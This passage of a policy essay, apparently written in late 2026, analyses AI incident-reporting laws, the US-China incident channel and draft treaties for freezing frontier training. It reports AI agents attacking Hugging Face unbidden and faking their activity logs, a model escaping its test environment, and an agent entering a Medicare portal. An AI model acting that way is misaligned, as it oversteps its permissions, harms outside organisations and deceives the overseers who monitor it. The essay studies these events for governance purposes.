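Press accounts mostly attribute this to the exclusion for evaluations, since the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The state could have argued more convincingly that the attack did not show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", since the law sets catastrophe at 50 casualties or $1 billion.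 Even that is debatable, because about 700 agents took part though no one had told them to.

In August OpenAI asked for a wider definition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes the request as a reversal. The company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that the attack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 after OpenAI and others opposed it. SB 1047's definition included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and the bill gave developers 72 hours to report.

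The definitions give very different results when applied to three of the four incidents. The dates assume that OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July.

| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (15 days) | No, according to the state | Apparently not | No |
| RAISE Act (72 hours, from 2027) | Same definition as SB 53 | Same | Same |
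| EU AI Act's definition alone | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| EU code of practice (5 days) | Probably, by 25 July | Probably | Probably |
| Vetoed SB 1047 (72 hours) | Probably, by 23 July | Arguable | Arguable |
| OpenAI's proposal, with SB 53's 15 days | Yes, by 4 August | Only if the agent was in training or testing | Yes |

The EU's basic definition covers computer intrusions poorly because an intrusion rarely causes one of its four outcomes by itself. Reading Australians' health records, for example, might breach their rights, but is unlikely to breach their rights under EU law. The code covers intrusions better because it explicitly mentions cyberattacks, but it binds only the companies that sign it and may not have been written with an unreleased model in mind.

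Shorter deadlines would have helped less than a wider definition. If OpenAI had noticed the access to the Medicare portal on the day it happened, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 3 July and a 72-hour limit by 21 June. But both limits run from the developer's discovery, so a company that noticed only in September, and reported promptly, would have met either one. In that case, the 84 days would be the time during which nobody looked. A duty to report works properly only if developers also have a duty to look for incidents, and OpenAI's proposal is better than the existing laws in this respect.

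### Near misses and severity

The day before OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed a separate incident in which an unreleased model had left its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The incident apparently hurt nobody and was, in nuclear terms, a near miss.

INES rates an event by its effects on people and the environment and by how many safeguards failed. This lets it rate near misses in which no radiation escaped. In 2002 the US regulator gave a level 3 rating to an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor. Nobody was exposed, but very little remained to prevent a serious accident. A similar scale for AI would rate the Hugging Face attack low for harm and rather high for failed safeguards, and the higher rating would set its overall level.

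Counting near misses matters because there are likely to be many for every disaster. If one escape in 50 ends in serious harm, then under a rule that covers only harm, the first reportable incident will come, on average, after 49 escapes that nobody had to report. Reporting also takes little effort. If missing a real warning is 1,000 times as bad as filing a needless report, the formula for false alarms and misses favours reporting once the probability that the warning is real reaches about 0.1 per cent.

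The Office of Emergency Services fairly objects that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A regulator that receives thousands of routine reports may overlook an important one. But a rule can separate incidents in which a model carried out the intrusion from those in which the company was only the victim, and the first kind is still rare enough for a regulator to read each report.

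Deciding what each level should activate is the harder design problem. INES avoids it because its ratings activate nothing, so regulators can rate events fairly honestly. If level 4 on an AI scale halted a developer's training, the company would argue for a 3, and a government that wanted its own industry to stay ahead might well agree. Experts could do the rating instead, but Fukushima's rating took a month to settle, even with measurements from a known site. A sensible scheme would probably use the first provisional rating to activate temporary measures and the final rating to decide whether they continue.

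### Who did it, and who would admit it

Isotopes and weather data can identify the source of fallout even when a government denies responsibility, as they did with the ruthenium detected in 2017. An intrusion by an AI agent carries no such signature. Hugging Face could tell that an automated attacker was in its systems, but only OpenAI had the records linking the attack to its own tests. If the model had been one that anyone can download, perhaps nobody would have had such records. A trigger that first required proof of which model was responsible would give a guilty developer time and a reason to hide its role.

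Alternatively, a victim's report could start the process. Both state laws allow members of the public to report incidents, so Hugging Face could in principle have reported on 16 July, four days before anyone knew whose agents were involved. But the states are required to review only developers' reports, and "may" review the rest. The victim would also have to explain why the event met a definition that depends largely on facts internal to the developer.

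Companies have several reasons to keep quiet, including the scrutiny that disclosure brings. After OpenAI's disclosure, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. A rival that had hidden a similar event would have faced neither. In July, KQED counted only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had disclosed containment failures, but cautioned that silence did not mean nothing had happened. Meta later disclosed one too, which supports that caution. Voluntary commitments were already limited before these disclosures. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, though OpenAI had described formal response plans.

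The penalties are too small to change this calculation much. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that SB 53 counts as large. Employees could report what their employer conceals, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the penalty for retaliating against them is only $10,000 per violation. It adds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour even after a report.

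Aviation encourages honest reporting by protecting people who admit mistakes. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and controllers since 1976, and now receives around 100,000 a year. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI scheme could copy this for near misses, while punishing concealment far more heavily than the incident itself. AI companies may still be somewhat less willing to report than pilots, because admitting a mistake could lose them market share.

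Outside investigators can check a company's account only as far as the company allows. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission and produced the best public description of the agents' behaviour. According to Mission Local, they agreed to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and not to assess the effectiveness of the company's safeguards or response. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, before that period began.

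### Harm that comes too late to warn

A radioactive cloud takes hours or days to reach the next country, which leaves time to hand out iodine tablets and keep children indoors. The Hugging Face attack lasted three days, the same length as New York's reporting deadline. A fast cyberattack would do most of its harm before any official read about it.

An incident trigger might work even less well for biological weapons, although the harm would come later. If a model helped somebody build one, the developer would probably see only a series of conversations, and the first visible incident would be an outbreak. Health authorities might take months to show that the disease was man-made and might never learn that a model had contributed. Under the second part of SB 53's definition, the incident would become reportable after the deaths. For dangers of this kind, a capability threshold that companies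 test for beforehand is the better trigger, even though capabilities are hard to measure.

Incident triggers are most useful when small incidents come before large ones, as they did in 2026. Anthropic's test breaches began in April, and OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May. If OpenAI had been required to report that activity within 15 days, a regulator would have known by 15 June at the latest, almost four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, though the regulator might not have acted. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and wants California to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. That is a reasonable aim for a first law, but it falls well short of an emergency trigger.

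### The US-China channel

The closest thing to an international trigger for AI incidents came out of President Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the administration's preferred term for AI), which was to meet by November. Stan (2026) writes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two governments would also set up a channel for AI incidents.

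The United States and China had not yet settled what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face incident would have met Triolo's definition but probably not Chan's.

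Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need its own companies to report incidents. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate essay, that neither government has that information now. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadline. China's regulators have wide powers over companies, but several agencies split the supervision of AI.

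In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still said the two countries were establishing the channel, so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also reported it as under development on 12 November. Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting in China that month that humans must remain involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement recorded the agreement. By the end of the month, neither government had announced using the channel.

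The channel could be valuable even if every warning arrived after the damage. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a call within hours could prevent retaliation. Beijing would have to believe the caller, though, and a government that had ordered an attack would make the same call. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would help, because each side could check the other's account when little was at stake.

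A channel between two governments also leaves out other countries. Two of the four incidents in the table hit Australia and Germany, and neither country would have received a warning through it. The 1986 Convention, by contrast, requires notice to any state that an accident may affect.

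## What would an international AI trigger have to specify, and would states obey it?

The US–China incident channel would carry a warning without obliging either government to act on it. Researchers have drafted agreements that go further and would stop AI training in every participating country at a sign of danger. These drafts describe in some detail what would have to stop, but few settle who decides that training must stop or how it may resume.

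### What the drafts leave open

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft treaty under which governments would ban any AI system trained with more than 10^24 operations and regulate those above 10^21. They would also write and regularly rehearse emergency plans for halting a dangerous training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model. But Miotti names no event short of the cap that would activate a plan, and leaves the enforcement agency to later negotiations.

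*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty closer to the IEA's design. Developers of models above a compute threshold would submit them during training to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make its developer pause. The institutes would also set the threshold, which in the earlier proposals the paper reviews ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The paper does not define "unacceptable" or explain how a pause would end. An institute may also get close access only to models developed in its own country, so governments would have to accept each other's results. Scholefield and colleagues consider China's participation essential, but China had no official national institute when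 they wrote.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) reject waiting for a trigger. They fear that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would cause human extinction. Their agreement would ban new training above 10^24 operations from the first day, although 50 to 100 existing models had passed that level by mid-2025. Smaller training runs above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

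They give three reasons for not waiting:

- Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before a developer trains it.
- Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires more intrusive measures.
- Chips keep spreading, and some governments may build secret data centres.

The second reason is the hardest to answer because a dangerous model may have been copied by the time a country responds, whereas a late response to an oil shortage still addresses the same shortage.

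Even this agreement contains a small emergency trigger. If delay would create a security risk, the head of its technical body could tighten the compute limits immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The body could also pause a monitored run that showed worrying behaviour, and the pause would last until the body judged the run safe.

Under a different proposal, the United States would promise in advance to pause for one month at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological progress enormously. A panel of experts would decide when the explosion had started, using benchmarks and economic figures as guidelines. During the month, governments would negotiate rules for what followed, and other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The plan depends on the United States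 leading its rivals by more than a month. It does not specify the benchmarks or what happens if the month ends without an agreement.

Another proposal, from September 2026, borrows the idea of "breakout time" from the 2015 Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a nuclear bomb. It would set the limit on AI low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need two or three years to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones, which would give inspectors time to catch a cheat. The overseers could tighten the limit by restricting chips, models or both. But nobody can calculate how fast AI will improve the way engineers can calculate how fast centrifuges enrich uranium. According to the proposal, an estimate of three years might really mean one. The proposal also assumes that AI may be able to improve itself without human help within one to two years. If so, the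 limit has already been passed, and the agreement would have to begin by destroying the weights of some of the best existing models.

### One trigger with all six parts

The specification below is an illustration. No government or company has proposed it.

| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Indicators | The ability of frontier models to carry out cyberattacks, and intrusions by AI agents |
| Threshold | Either a probability of at least 5 per cent that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, or a break-in by an agent at an outside organisation when nobody told it to |
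| Finding | Developers report within 72 hours. Nine independent evaluators decide by majority within seven days and publish their reasons |
| Decision rule | Ten states belong, including the United States and China. The freeze takes effect after 48 hours unless seven vote to stop it |
| Obligations | For 30 days, no developer may start or continue a run above 10^26 operations that is larger than any it has completed. Inspectors check the data centres |
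| End | The freeze lapses after 30 days unless the evaluators make a new finding |

The 5 per cent figure comes from the earlier assumption that a miss does about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. The evaluators would also have to publish their reasons when they decline to act, to avoid repeating the EU's record of imposing no fines.

The list of dangers matters as much as the percentage. If the rule had also covered help with biological weapons, it would probably have activated in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave such help.

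### August and September 2026

Suppose the trigger had been in force since 1 July 2026. Suppose also that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack 72 hours after tracing it to its own agents, and that evaluators had learned of each of the other events on the day the company disclosed it or the government concerned received a report.

| Event | Report | Finding | Freeze begins | Freeze lapses |
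|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 23 July | 30 July | 1 August | 31 August |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | 30 July | 6 August | 8 August | 7 September |
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra | 7 August | 14 August | 16 August | 15 September |
| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 10 September | 17 September | 19 September | 19 October |

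The trigger would have activated on 1 August, and overlapping findings would have kept the freeze in place until 15 September. A second freeze would have begun on 19 September if the evaluators had concluded that nobody told the agent to enter the Medicare portal. The two freezes would have covered 75 of the 79 days from 1 August to 19 October.

The freeze would have had little effect on OpenAI for most of August, because the company was already holding back its largest planned run. It restarted that run on 28 August. If the run exceeded the limit, as seems likely, OpenAI would have had to wait another 18 days. Anthropic, which saw no need for a pause of its own that month, would have had to hold back any run above the limit for the whole freeze.

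The freeze would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing Astra on 3 September, because it covers only training. A government worried about the model that had activated the trigger would need a separate power to restrict its use.

A trigger would also not cover dangers that its drafters did not list. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. Experts considered the attack impractical because of the computing power it needs, but cryptographers formed an emergency review group, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article. The discovery involved no break-in and probably would not count as exploiting a flaw in a well-defended system. Within days, and without any agreed criteria, the government assessed that such discoveries posed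 no "immediate and widespread threat", and the White House repeated that assessment on 3 December.

This exercise also assumes that companies would have disclosed the same things on the same dates even if those disclosures could trigger a freeze. OpenAI might have taken longer to announce its doubts about Astra if the announcement had stopped training at both OpenAI and its competitors.

### Gamed tests and false alarms

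If a developer refused access to its model, the evaluators could treat the refusal as meeting the threshold. It would be harder to catch a developer that cooperated but withheld its best methods of drawing out the model's abilities. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti that tests should be concrete enough to persuade policymakers by themselves, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Nobody could run such a trial in seven days, so the evaluators would need to be working inside the companies, with their tests prepared, before any alarm.

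Frequent false alarms are a more serious weakness of the illustration. None of the four events is known to have killed anyone, so a government that judged by harm done would call all of them false alarms. After two freezes in three months, several members would probably stop cooperating.

A less drastic first step for incidents would help. A break-in could lead to an inspection, with a freeze only if the developer could not show within ten days that it had closed the security gap. Under that rule, Astra would be the only certain activation, lasting from 16 August to 15 September. It was also the strongest case, because OpenAI later confirmed the danger.

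Thirty days is also less than one company has accepted voluntarily. Anthropic is delaying its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if its progress on security was unsatisfactory in January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But Anthropic chose its own date, whereas a trigger could interrupt a run halfway and leave expensive chips without their planned work.

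### What would take the place of oil stocks?

IEA members can release oil within weeks because they bought it years earlier. A freeze on AI training by itself gives governments only time, and they would have to prepare ways of using it in advance.

Inspectors would first need a list of the chips. Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and bring it under monitoring (a set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). The illustrative freeze is a quarter as long, so without an existing inventory it would end while inspectors were still finding the data centres. A higher cut-off would help, because a run above 10^26 operations needs thousands of chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide.

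Governments would also need inspectors with security clearance, engineers ready to repair the flaws a model had found, and legal orders drafted beforehand. Miotti's rehearsals are a sensible addition, because a government that has never stopped a training run probably won't know whom to call at each company when an emergency begins.

Some of the groundwork has started for other reasons. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to create an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the January date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These measures could give evaluators somebody to work with inside each company. But the accord is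 voluntary, and an auditor hired by the company is a weak substitute for an independent panel.

### Two rival states

A freeze binding only American companies would help Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese developer caught up. A 30-day freeze that China did not match would use up about a sixth of that lead, and the two freezes in the table would use up nearly half.

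If both countries freeze, they have to agree on the limit, and each way of setting it favours one side. The illustration ties the limit to each developer's own largest run. China would object, because its companies are behind and could not train anything larger than they already have. If the limit were the largest run completed anywhere, Chinese companies could keep growing while American ones stood still, and Washington would object. The difference is tolerable in a 30-day freeze, but in an open-ended one it would probably decide whether either side signed.

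The obligation would also have to be reciprocal. If inspectors could not confirm within a few days that one country's developers had stopped, the other country's developers should be free to continue. Each government would then have a reason to admit inspectors, because refusing would release the other from its obligation.

### Secret training

Critics of any pause ask what would stop a government from continuing in secret. Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000. On their assumptions about efficiency, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days and would need almost four months to reach 10^26. A cluster small enough to escape notice therefore could not complete a run above the illustrative limit during a freeze.

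Secret work is thus a much weaker objection to a short freeze than to a ban lasting decades. It is still a serious one because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability, which makes a hidden cluster of fixed size more useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold fall per year and would therefore restrict research into better training methods, a measure the illustration does not include. Even Anthropic's voluntary delay lets smaller research continue, and Amodei expects this to make up for part of the lost time.

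### Acting too late

Astra had already shown its abilities when OpenAI reported its doubts. The trigger would have delayed Astra's successor. That delay limits the damage but does not answer MIRI's second argument. Developers could also have used Astra during the freeze to help design the successor, unless another rule prohibited this.

Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next one would fill part of this gap. It would apply to every such model, so nobody would first have to find that the model was dangerous. Setting the trigger at a low probability of danger also helps. In the illustration, the evaluators would have acted when OpenAI admitted it could not rule out the danger, and the freeze would have started 16 days before the company confirmed the danger.

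Neither measure would help if a model became dangerous in a single jump between two evaluations. A government that considers such a jump likely would do better to impose restrictions from the start, despite their drawbacks. A government that expects gradual progress can reasonably prefer a trigger, because the restrictions then begin only when there is some evidence that they are needed. Neither side has good evidence about how large the next jump will be.

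### Where the companies stand

The largest American developers now ask for limits that apply to all of them. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours after Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply, and proposed that companies assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. The same day, OpenAI published its own call for limits, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact that keeps people in control of AI.

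David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that help the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that only large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of compliance. That is a fair criticism of compulsory audits for every model, but it hardly applies to a freeze on runs above 10^26 operations, which few small firms could afford. The companies' sincerity is harder to judge. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market on 19 November, and a common freeze would also protect whoever was ahead when it began.

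A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". In the 1970s, Congress had to give oil companies a legal defence against antitrust claims. A freeze ordered by governments would reduce this risk, since companies would be obeying an order instead of agreeing among themselves.

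### Where the governments stand

President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his term for AI, and would not allow it. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) also quotes him as calling the technology "almost completely good" but needing careful management. An international panel that could stop American training runs is a clear example of the kind of regulation he rejected.

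China's public statements are warmer but commit it to little. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, Xi Jinping told Trump at their meeting that day that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). That principle is compatible with or without a freeze. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails, but this is unconfirmed and the article doesn't say what the guardrails are. Washington had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China just before the meeting, so Beijing could easily suspect that an American proposal for a freeze was another way of holding China back.

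The most practical step so far concerns testing. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to share good practice in evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A joint panel would depend on each side's evaluators trusting the other's results, which they have almost no experience of doing yet.

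### Would they obey?

Given these positions, the United States would not sign the illustrative trigger, and China would have little reason to sign if the United States did not. The more useful question is whether either country would comply if a future government signed.

Most of the ten members would have no developer large enough for the freeze to affect, so they could let it proceed without any burden to themselves. The United States would need six of them to stop it. If it failed, up to eight governments would in effect be ordering the other two to act. The EU's attempt to distribute refugees after its 2015 vote shows that such an order may achieve little.

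Giving each of the two countries a veto would remove that problem, but it would also remove most of the trigger's force. Scher and colleagues accept vetoes in their agreement because they see no prospect of an arrangement without both countries. Vetoes are less of a problem there because the ban would already be in place, and a veto would block only changes to it. In a scheme where training continues until somebody activates the freeze, a veto would let either country block the freeze. If both need a way to refuse, a public right to opt out would be better than a veto, because a government that used it would also release its rival from the freeze and would have to explain why it disagreed with the evaluators.

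The United States would also need a law to comply. No federal statute gives an agency clear power to stop a training run because a panel has found a model dangerous, and Congress passed no such law in the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays. A president who wanted to obey would have to rely on emergency powers written for other purposes, and companies could challenge their use in court for longer than the freeze would last. China's government could stop its companies more quickly, but outsiders would find it harder to confirm that the companies had stopped.

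States are most likely to comply when the freeze disrupts them least and each government can check that the other is complying. This favours a short freeze on a few very large training runs, monitored by inspectors whom both sides already admit to their data centres for routine visits.
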